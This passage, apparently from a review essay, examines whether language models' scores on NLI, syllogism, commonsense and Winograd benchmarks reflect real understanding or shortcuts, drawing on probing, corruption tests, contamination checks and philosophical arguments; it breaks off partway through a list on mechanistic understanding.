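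### Copies of BERT that pass and copies that fail

Models that were never debiased avoid this complication. Some of the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned on MNLI handled the non-entailed overlap pairs far better than others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared the ten copies that did best on those pairs with the ten that did worst.

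BERT processes a text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Using a technique called stitching, Brown and colleagues connected the early layers of one copy of BERT directly to the late layers of another and measured how well the hybrid did on MNLI. If the two copies represent sentences in the same way where they are joined, the hybrid should work about as well as the originals.

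Hybrids that switched early from the first copy's layers to the second's lost almost no accuracy, whichever copies they combined. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first copy, hybrids of a good and a bad copy lost a significant amount of accuracy, while hybrids of two good copies or two bad ones still lost almost none. The copies therefore seem to share most of their processing and to differ only near the end.

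Brown and colleagues' finding is evidence that a better HANS score can reflect a different internal strategy. They found the difference using only MNLI examples, so it isn't a peculiarity of the HANS sentences. Luck doesn't explain the better scores either, since it would not make the copies that scored well compatible with each other and incompatible with the rest.

The researchers describe the good copies as using grammatical features and the bad ones as treating a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. Stitching shows that the late layers of the two groups are adapted to different inputs, but not what either group computes from them, so it does not establish that description. The good copies were also good only by comparison. Their accuracy on the pairs in question was at most about 50%, so their strategy, whatever it was, often failed.

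### Probes and grammatical performance

If a probe showed that a model encodes the grammar of a sentence, a correct answer that depends on grammar would look less like a shortcut. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probe results predict behaviour in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*.

Researchers trained three kinds of probe on 32 language models to recover which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. They then tested the same models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

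Models whose structure was easier to recover did not do reliably better on BLiMP. The most successful probe explained about 5% of the differences in BLiMP scores between models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). Agarwal and colleagues also analyzed 13 grammatical topics separately and found a significant relationship only for the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to. They distrust even that result, because a control probe trained on word meanings, with no information about grammar, also predicted scores on one of the tests.

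They also compared individual sentences. A model should need the link between a verb and its subject to choose the right verb form. On three of the four difficult tests they examined, the probe's success in finding the crucial link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, while two unrelated coin tosses would agree about half the time.

The study covers only English and models of up to 8 billion weights, and it did not test the effect of altering the representations. A model may also encode grammar in a form that these probes cannot detect. Still, the study is a reason to be cautious about all the probing results above, including the finding that a cue is easier to extract from BERT's representations after debiasing. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that direct tests of behaviour remain the best measure of what a model knows about grammar, so the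 evidence would have to come mainly from tests like HANS.

### Right answers for the right reasons

Experimenters can learn more about why a model gives an answer by changing the input and seeing how the answer changes. Ravuru and Srivastava used this method to choose which of ten candidate cues to use in debiasing. They had a language model rewrite MNLI examples to remove a cue without changing the correct label. If a classifier had been relying on the cue, the probability it gives to the label associated with that cue should fall.

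BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. One of the strongest cues in the data, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had no detectable effect on either model. There were only 27 usable rewrites for this cue, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa shows that two models can learn different shortcuts from the same dataset, which counting words in the data would not have revealed.

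They repeated the test on debiased versions of BERT. Product of experts reduced the average effect of the cues by about 52%, with large differences between runs, and three other methods reduced it by 60% to 62%. So BERT still relied substantially on the cues after the training that had raised its average on the non-entailed HANS pairs from 5% to 33%. The measurement is rough, since a rewrite can change more than the cue. A person checked 50 of the rewritten pairs and found that the original label still clearly applied to 45.

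This method only covers cues that a person or program has proposed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that methods for analysing a network's internal workings could find shortcuts in an NLI model that no person had thought of, measure how much the model uses them, and remove them. That would address the main weakness of premise (3), its dependence on a complete list of alternatives, but the paper presents this as a possibility, not something researchers can already do.

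Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) argue in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* that a model should be right for the right reasons. In the example of the doctors and the lawyer, the right reason to answer "non-entailment" is that the visitor and the person visited have swapped places. Direct evidence that a model uses this reason would come from changing only its internal record of who visited whom and finding that its answer changed to match. None of the experiments above did this. Retraining and debiasing changed the scores, probes and stitching revealed differences inside the models, and the rewrites tested for ten wrong reasons. A model that passed all these checks could still be relying on a cue that nobody had listed.

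## Models that were never trained on the benchmark

Debiasing changes what a model learns from a benchmark's training set. A large language model that answers from a prompt isn't trained on that set, but it can still reach the right label without the intended reasoning. Its pretraining text may include the benchmark or contain the answer elsewhere, or the model may have learned shortcuts that also work outside the benchmark. For example, two sentences made of the same words usually mean much the same thing, so a model could learn something like the overlap rule from ordinary text.

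### Prompted models on HANS

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on 600 HANS pairs, half of them entailed, with eight solved MNLI examples in the prompt. A second version of the prompt added written-out reasoning to the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Entailed | Non-entailed | Entailed, with reasoning | Non-entailed, with reasoning |
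|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 99 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

Without reasoning in the prompt, GPT-4's errors were mostly the ones that the overlap rules predict, but it was right on 64% of the non-entailed pairs, where the first fine-tuned BERT had scored between 4% and 16%. The GPT-3.5 model made the opposite error, rejecting too many entailed pairs. Adding reasoning to the prompt lowered accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for eight of the ten models, and GPT-3 then answered "entailment" almost every time.

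Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM trained further on many tasks written as instructions, did much worse than PaLM on the non-entailed pairs. If those tasks included NLI datasets, as such collections often do, Flan-PaLM had been fine-tuned on the kind of data from which models learn the shortcut. For many commercial models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included such datasets, so "never trained on the benchmark" is partly an assumption.

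Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested GPT-4o without any solved examples. The model scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS, where fine-tuned BERT had done little better than guessing. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, showing who did what to whom, raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MNLI score to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model answer "non-entailment" more often. This helps on HANS, where GPT-4o needed to reject more pairs, but lowers accuracy elsewhere, so the higher HANS score doesn't necessarily show better reasoning.

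Fine-tuning a large model on MNLI may bring the overlap shortcut back. After ordinary fine-tuning on part of MNLI, the LLaMA and Qwen models in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* got over 99% of the entailed HANS pairs right but fewer than half of the non-entailed ones. On the non-entailed pairs, both did worse than the much older GPT-3 and PaLM had done with eight examples in a prompt. The experiment tested only fine-tuned versions of the two models, which are also much smaller than GPT-4o, so it can't show whether fine-tuning created the shortcut or failed to remove an existing one.

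### Prompted models on Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI consists of examples that crowdworkers wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. The best RoBERTa model of 2019, trained on data from all three rounds, averages about 56%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report averages of 71.4% for GPT-4o, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, all with no examples in the prompt.

The third round is still hard for smaller models. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested two sizes each of Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 on it. Without examples, the models' macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) ranged from 45.5 to 61.5. The larger Gemma model got the best result with examples, scoring 66.8 when given 24.

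These scores are easier to interpret than RoBERTa's, because nobody selected the test items to fool the newer models. But the items have been public for years, so some of the newer models' advantage could come from having seen them.

### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for the source of such scores with an input corruption test, which removes or shuffles words a reader needs and checks whether accuracy stays high. Without their nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The pets are sitting on a couch" become "Two are running through a" and "The are sitting on a". Few people could tell whether the second contradicts the first. If a model still gives the original label far more often than chance, the benchmark must contain other clues to the answer, which counts against it as a test of understanding.

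They tested eight large language models and, for comparison, fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa. Because the systems start from different scores, they measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each one keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy on corrupted input − chance) / (accuracy on intact input − chance).

R is the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains after the text is corrupted, so 100 means no loss of accuracy and 0 means accuracy fell to chance. RoBERTa, for instance, scores 87.8% on intact MNLI and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so RoBERTa's R is 100 × 39.5/54.5, or about 72.

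Plain accuracy can make R too low for a prompted model, because corrupted input pushes such models towards a single label. When the nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items in three test sets. This is probably because prompted models tend to give some answer words more than others, whatever the input. Clear sentences usually provide enough evidence to outweigh this tendency, but damaged ones often don't. Some models favour a single label even on clear sentences. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) screened small models on controlled NLI items and found that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave nearly every item the same label, while Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 handled the task reliably.

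To correct for the preference, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all items before choosing the highest. Here is an invented item with log-probabilities as scores:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on this item | −3.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Average over all items | −3.0 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Difference | 0.0 | −0.3 | +1.0 |

The model would answer "neutral", as it does for almost every item, but "contradiction" was more probable than usual for this item, so the corrected answer is "contradiction". The correction can change results a great deal. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI without nouns is 22 by plain accuracy and 49 after the correction.

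The table gives percent accuracy on intact input and R after removing the nouns. The Adversarial NLI figures are averages over its three rounds. The scores needed for the correction are unavailable for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so their R is based on plain accuracy, as is RoBERTa's.

| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R | Adversarial NLI, intact | Adversarial NLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
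| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly keeps between 36% and 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. The Adversarial NLI values are less precise. For example, OLMo 3 7B is only 18 points above chance there, so a one-point change in its accuracy on the corrupted items changes its R by more than five points. Still, the gap between the benchmarks is large and in the same direction for every system.

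Model size made little difference. The two OLMo models learned from the same data, and the larger one is ten points better on intact Adversarial NLI, but both keep almost the same share of their performance when MNLI text is damaged. Also training RoBERTa on sentences without nouns raises its score on such sentences from 72.8% to 77.7%, but five noun-free examples in a prompt gave OLMo no consistent advantage over five intact ones.

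### Memorised items or surviving cues

MNLI's high values have two obvious explanations. The models may recognise items they saw in pretraining, even with words missing, or the remaining words may contain cues to the label. The first explanation is plausible because MNLI is old and widely copied.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for contamination in three ways. They first hid a word in each item and had Qwen3.8-27B predict it. When the model could not copy the word from the other sentence of the pair, it was right in 23% to 35% of cases, and about as often in Adversarial NLI as in MNLI. Next they measured the probability a model gave to each item's least likely words, which should be higher for text it saw in training. OLMo 3 32B gave these words the highest probability in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, probably because their premises come from Wikipedia.

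For the third check, the researchers could search pretraining text directly, because the text used for the OLMo models is public. They searched an earlier OLMo collection for runs of 13 consecutive words from the test items. They found premises from 72% of the items in the first round of Adversarial NLI but from only 21% of those in MNLI, the benchmark on which the models remain accurate. Longer hypotheses appeared in only 1% to 4% of cases on either benchmark.

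They then compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they hadn't, for four models, four test sets and five kinds of corruption. Seven of the 80 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. This is good evidence that familiarity with a premise doesn't help. But a premise doesn't give away the answer without its hypothesis and label, and they found too few hypotheses to repeat the comparison with those.

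The other explanation, that the models use surviving cues, predicts that accuracy will drop least on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and only as long as the corruption leaves the cue words in place. Both predictions held for Qwen and the two OLMo models on MNLI. Removing nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points less on these "easy" items than on the others, and shuffling the words lowered it by 10.2 points less. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which deletes "not", "no" and "never", lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items than on the others across the three models.

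The remaining models did not fit this pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on the easy items without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave the reason open, because they can't rule out that these models had memorised MNLI or use cues the simple classifier misses, such as word overlap.

### New items that no model had seen

Items written after a model's training can't be in its training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses in two styles. For the first style, the models received MNLI's instructions and examples from it. For the second, the instructions forbade the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers dropped every item on which a volunteer disagreed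 or reported a problem. This left 368 items, of which 168 were in the first style, 148 were in the second, and 52 were pairs of sentences from older and newer versions of the same article.

As planned, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored higher on the MNLI-style items (65.5%) than on the cue-free ones (41.9%). The table shows percent accuracy on intact cue-free items, followed by R for two corruptions.

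| Model | Cue-free, intact | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Nouns and verbs only: MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
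| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones, and roughly as much as on MNLI itself. Memorisation can't explain this, because the items were new. When function words were removed instead, all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the cue-free items. Cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which might account for some of the difference between the styles. But within the MNLI-style set, where the style is the same, removing nouns also reduced accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones.

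The first column matters most for premise (3), that a model which succeeds where shortcuts fail is using the intended reasoning. A model that relied on MNLI's hypothesis cues should score about as low on the cue-free items as the classifier, which got 42%, but all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, so they must have related the hypothesis to the premise in some way. However, the cue-free items do not control for shortcuts that compare the two sentences, such as the overlap rule. They are also easy, because the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

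### The reasoning model and the biomedical questions

Grok 4.7 writes out reasoning before it answers, and it is the only system that kept nearly as much on Adversarial NLI as on MNLI. This might mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on a benchmark's cues, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one model and the first 400 items of each task. Grok's R also comes from plain accuracy, a method that made DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R far too low, so a correction might widen Grok's gap. On the new items, Grok showed the same preference for MNLI style as the other systems.

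A model can also stay accurate on damaged text because it learned about the subject in training. BioASQ contains 1,519 yes/no questions about biomedicine, each with passages that contain the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the passages and left the questions intact. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is "yes" than to a random question whose answer is "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

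| Share of above-chance AUC kept | MNLI | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Without the premise or passages | 26–51% | 64–89% |
| With nouns and verbs only | 38–47% | 83–96% |

Cues in the wording of the questions can't explain BioASQ's high values, because a classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. The models most likely answered using medical knowledge.

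Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score neither confirms nor refutes understanding, which they regard as a matter of degree. Understanding is enough for a high score on MNLI but isn't necessary, since models can still solve much of the benchmark when the sentence pairs are too damaged for a reader to follow. This doesn't show that the models fail to understand intact pairs, and their scores on the cue-free items suggest that they can draw the inference without the cues. On BioASQ, a model can understand a question and not need the evidence to answer it.

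The researchers list several limitations. Their search for contamination covered the data of an older OLMo model and would miss paraphrased copies of a benchmark. They used one prompt per task, and another might give different scores. The new items are few and in English, a single volunteer labelled most of them, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker.

### Syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions

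On BioASQ, background knowledge leads to the right answer. Researchers can test whether a model follows the text by choosing items on which that knowledge leads to the wrong answer. Syllogisms are suitable because an argument can be valid even if its conclusion is false. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, but its conclusion is unbelievable. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. People often judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, an error psychologists call belief bias.

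In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three more versions of each by replacing the main terms with nonsense words such as "blargs", switching the premises, or doing both. The models had to say whether the conclusion followed. On average they were 10.8 points more accurate when the logically correct answer matched what belief would suggest than when the two conflicted. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models.

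| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 |

The differences for the weaker models are misleading, because nonsense conclusions count as unbelievable. From the totals that Poddar and colleagues report, one can work out how many items of each kind there are:

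| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Logic and belief agree on 82 items (18 + 64) and conflict on 78. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 78% of the first group right (64 of 82) and 26% of the second (20 of 78), a difference of 52 points, without having any beliefs.

Llama 3.2 3B behaves much like such a program, since it accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms. Its tendency to reject conclusions predicts a difference of about 43 points, so belief explains only about four more. Gemma 3 27B accepted most conclusions, which predicts a difference of about −25 points. The actual difference was −13.7, which suggests that belief raised it by about 11 points.

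The best models' results don't have this problem. Four of the 14 models got at least 97% right even where logic and belief conflict, which they couldn't have done by always favouring one answer or by relying on belief. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that avoided the imbalance by dividing its 960 syllogisms evenly among the four kinds. The scoring also penalised systems whose answers depended on belief.

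Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably remove belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to reason in steps and ignore plausibility still often argued for the believable conclusion. Models trained to reason at length may do better. *DERELAB* (2026) studied how models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it, and found confirmation bias in almost all of them, but in Qwen3-32B with extended thinking the bias nearly vanished on one of the two kinds of problem.

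### Hidden constraints in everyday requests

Syllogisms require a model to set aside what it knows about the world, but practical questions often require it to use that knowledge. In February 2026 many people on social media shared a question that asked chatbots whether someone with a dirty car should walk or drive to the nearest car wash, 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, as the short distance suggests, but the car has to be there to be washed. Like Levesque's question about the crocodile and the steeplechase, the question depends on a fact that the text leaves out.

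In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 142 such scenarios and tested 14 models on them. The models averaged 84.2%, but only 61.5% when the hidden constraint was that something had to be present at the destination.

Here too, a correct answer is ambiguous, because a model could answer "drive" either by taking into account that the car must be at the car wash or by always recommending driving. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the raters clearly agreed.

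They call a model selective if it chooses the more demanding action when the constraint applies and the easier one when it doesn't. If p_A and p_R are the shares of answers that choose the demanding action in the two cases, selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always chooses the demanding action has p_A = p_R = 1. It gets a perfect score on the questions with a constraint, but its selectivity is zero.

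| | p_A, constraint applies | p_R, constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied a constraint where there was none more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten on the half of the questions that had a constraint, but fourth on the full set. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was as selective as the people. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep.

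HANS has the same problem, since a model could get every non-entailed pair right by rejecting everything. This problem can also make an ineffective remedy look effective. On the researchers' larger question set, a prompt telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of questions it got right every time from 65.8% to 74.8%, but on the validated pairs the same prompt slightly reduced its selectivity. Automatic grading can also add errors. When the researchers told a language model about the constraint and had it grade answers to questions that lacked the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

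Li and colleagues tested how models weigh the constraint by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They measured how strongly seven models with public weights preferred walking to driving, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that understood the problem would prefer to drive to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking declined with distance in all seven models, along much the same curve as for the coffee shop but shifted towards driving. Six of them still recommended walking to the car wash at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving, but only because it had little preference for walking in general, even to a coffee shop ten metres away.

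Newer and larger models still miss constraints of this type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the ten models in the paired test recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Many of these errors seem to come from failing to identify the constraint. When the researchers added a clause that stated the missing fact without giving the answer, Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 16 percentage points more often than with an irrelevant clause of the same length.

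## What "understanding" has to mean for the argument to work

People who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether a model understands, because they use the word in at least four different senses. The table applies each sense to a common example from research, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large."

| What understanding is | What a model needs in order to understand the sentence |
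|---|---|
| Reliable behaviour | It answers questions about this and similar sentences correctly, however people phrase them. |
| The right internal process | It also gets its answers by working out how size and fit are related. |
| A link to intentions or the world | It connects "trophy" and "suitcase" to objects, or to what the speaker wants to convey. |
| What an observer may infer | It does well enough on a suitable test to justify relying on it for a stated purpose. |

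Premise (4), that using the intended reasoning counts as understanding, is plausible on some of these meanings and false on others. The trophy sentence comes from a test called the Winograd schema challenge. After models passed it, its designers had to decide what passing meant.

### The Winograd schema challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022), which recounts its history.

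A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The program has to identify what the pronoun refers to. People do this without noticing that there is a choice, apparently by using what they know about objects and containers.

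The pairing defeats any trick that ignores the changed word. A program that always picks the nearest noun, for instance, is right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so it scores 50%. Niven and Kao later used the same principle in their mirrored arguments. Levesque also ruled out pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away:

- "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]" is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic.
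- "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow]" is too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis produced about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences. Many researchers use the first 273. For several years programs did little better than guessing. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the collection to 2018.

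| Date | System | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six competition entries | 60 similar pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | First system above chance | 285 schema sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | A pretrained model developed by Kocijan and others | 273 schema sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on similar problems | 273 schema sentences | 90.1% |

People score around 95%. In 2020 GPT-3 reached 88.3% without any fine-tuning.

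Kocijan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the challenge had failed as a test of common sense. Models had become very good at resolving pronouns, but there was little evidence that they could consistently reason with everyday knowledge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* likewise attributes the outcome to weaknesses in the challenge that a program can exploit without human-level intelligence.

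In 2018 Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke Levesque's rule against word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57% on average, or (37 + 118)/273. Associations this obvious could therefore explain the 2018 score but not the 90% reached in 2019.

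### Reliable behaviour across cases

If understanding is reliable behaviour, a model understands when it is right wherever a competent reader would be, however it gets its answers. The argument then doesn't need premise (3), the inference from score to method, because a test measures a sample of the behaviour itself. Anti-biased tests are valuable on this view because they add cases that ordinary tests mostly leave out.

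Understanding is difficult to test because a test samples so few cases. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs but only 30 templates. Teachers have the same problem, yet a short exam can show fairly well whether a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the limited number of ways people misunderstand a concept. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will define the haiku wrongly, write bad ones and misjudge other people's, so one question about the definition is enough to reveal all these errors.

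They call a set of questions a keystone if nobody with a mistaken idea of the concept could answer all of them correctly. Formally, let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set such that

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

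The guarantee covers only the interpretations in *F*ₕ. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways people never do, a model may pass the exam and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress visitors. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when asked to fill a gap in such a poem, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, and it recognised this when asked.

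To see how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model gave a correct definition, the researchers checked whether it could also recognise, produce and edit examples. About 40% of the examples the models produced and 40% of their edits were wrong. For recognition, the researchers report a rate of 0.55, but this is double the actual error rate, scaled so that guessing would score 1. The models were therefore wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

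These results are good evidence that a correct definition is a poor test of a model, which may have read thousands of definitions. They are weaker evidence that models misunderstand in ways that no person could. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the objection that people might fail these tasks too by giving examples of errors that people who know the concept would not make, rather than scores from people who had first defined it correctly. Some tasks were hard to judge, such as finding psychological biases in posts from an internet forum. A wrong answer may also be a slip in performance rather than a gap in competence. All seven models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

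The formal point does not depend on the percentages, and it also applies to anti-biased tests. HANS works like a keystone against its three shortcut rules, but passing it does not rule out other shortcuts. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a larger keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. This only modestly improved the chance that a model would answer all ten further questions correctly. That is a strict standard, though, because a model that is right 95% of the time would meet it only 60% of the time.

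Robust accuracy can establish understanding in this first sense only if the tests vary the kind of question as well as the sentences. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned on Winograd schemas may "know" that small objects fit into large containers when it resolves a pronoun, but not when it does anything else. Asking the same model which box a lamp will fit into would test that.

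### The right internal process

The philosopher Ned Block made the classic case against equating understanding with behaviour in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first gives his opponents the best definition he can, on which a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This definition doesn't rely on a judge who might be easily fooled, and it covers remarks that nobody happens to make.

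Block then describes a machine that meets the definition for conversations up to some fixed length. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would answer every question as an intelligent person might, but it only searches a list. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He was writing about intelligence in general, but a machine that looked up every answer about trophies and suitcases would be just as poor a candidate for understanding the sentences.

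It doesn't follow that only human processes count. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms differ from ours throughout. Denying that they are intelligent would be mere prejudice. His argument rules out the list but doesn't establish which other processes are good enough.

Block's list also doesn't make test scores useless as evidence of process. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words. If only one in a billion made sense, there would still be more sensible strings than atoms in the Earth. A real system that keeps answering new questions correctly can't be using Block's list, so its success is some evidence that it computes the answers. But a system could store a list that covers a particular benchmark. All of HANS would fit easily on a phone, which is why contamination is a serious worry.

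The shortcuts this debate is about all fall between the list and the intended reasoning. To rule them out, researchers would have to look inside the model. Probes show what information is available there but not whether the model uses it. Researchers have gone further than probing with a small network called Othello-GPT, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss at length in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

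Othello is a board game in which players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own, so one move can change many squares. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to propose legal moves, even after an opening they had removed from its training data. Probes could read the state of almost every square from its internal activity. The researchers then changed this internal record, for instance by turning a black disc white, and the network proposed moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

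This shows that the network relied on a representation of the board and not just on common sequences of moves. The experiments on HANS did not provide this kind of evidence. However, Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, so the same result may not hold for ordinary language.

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels of it in language models:

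1. A model has conceptual understanding if it recognises different descriptions as being about one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers turned this feature up to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
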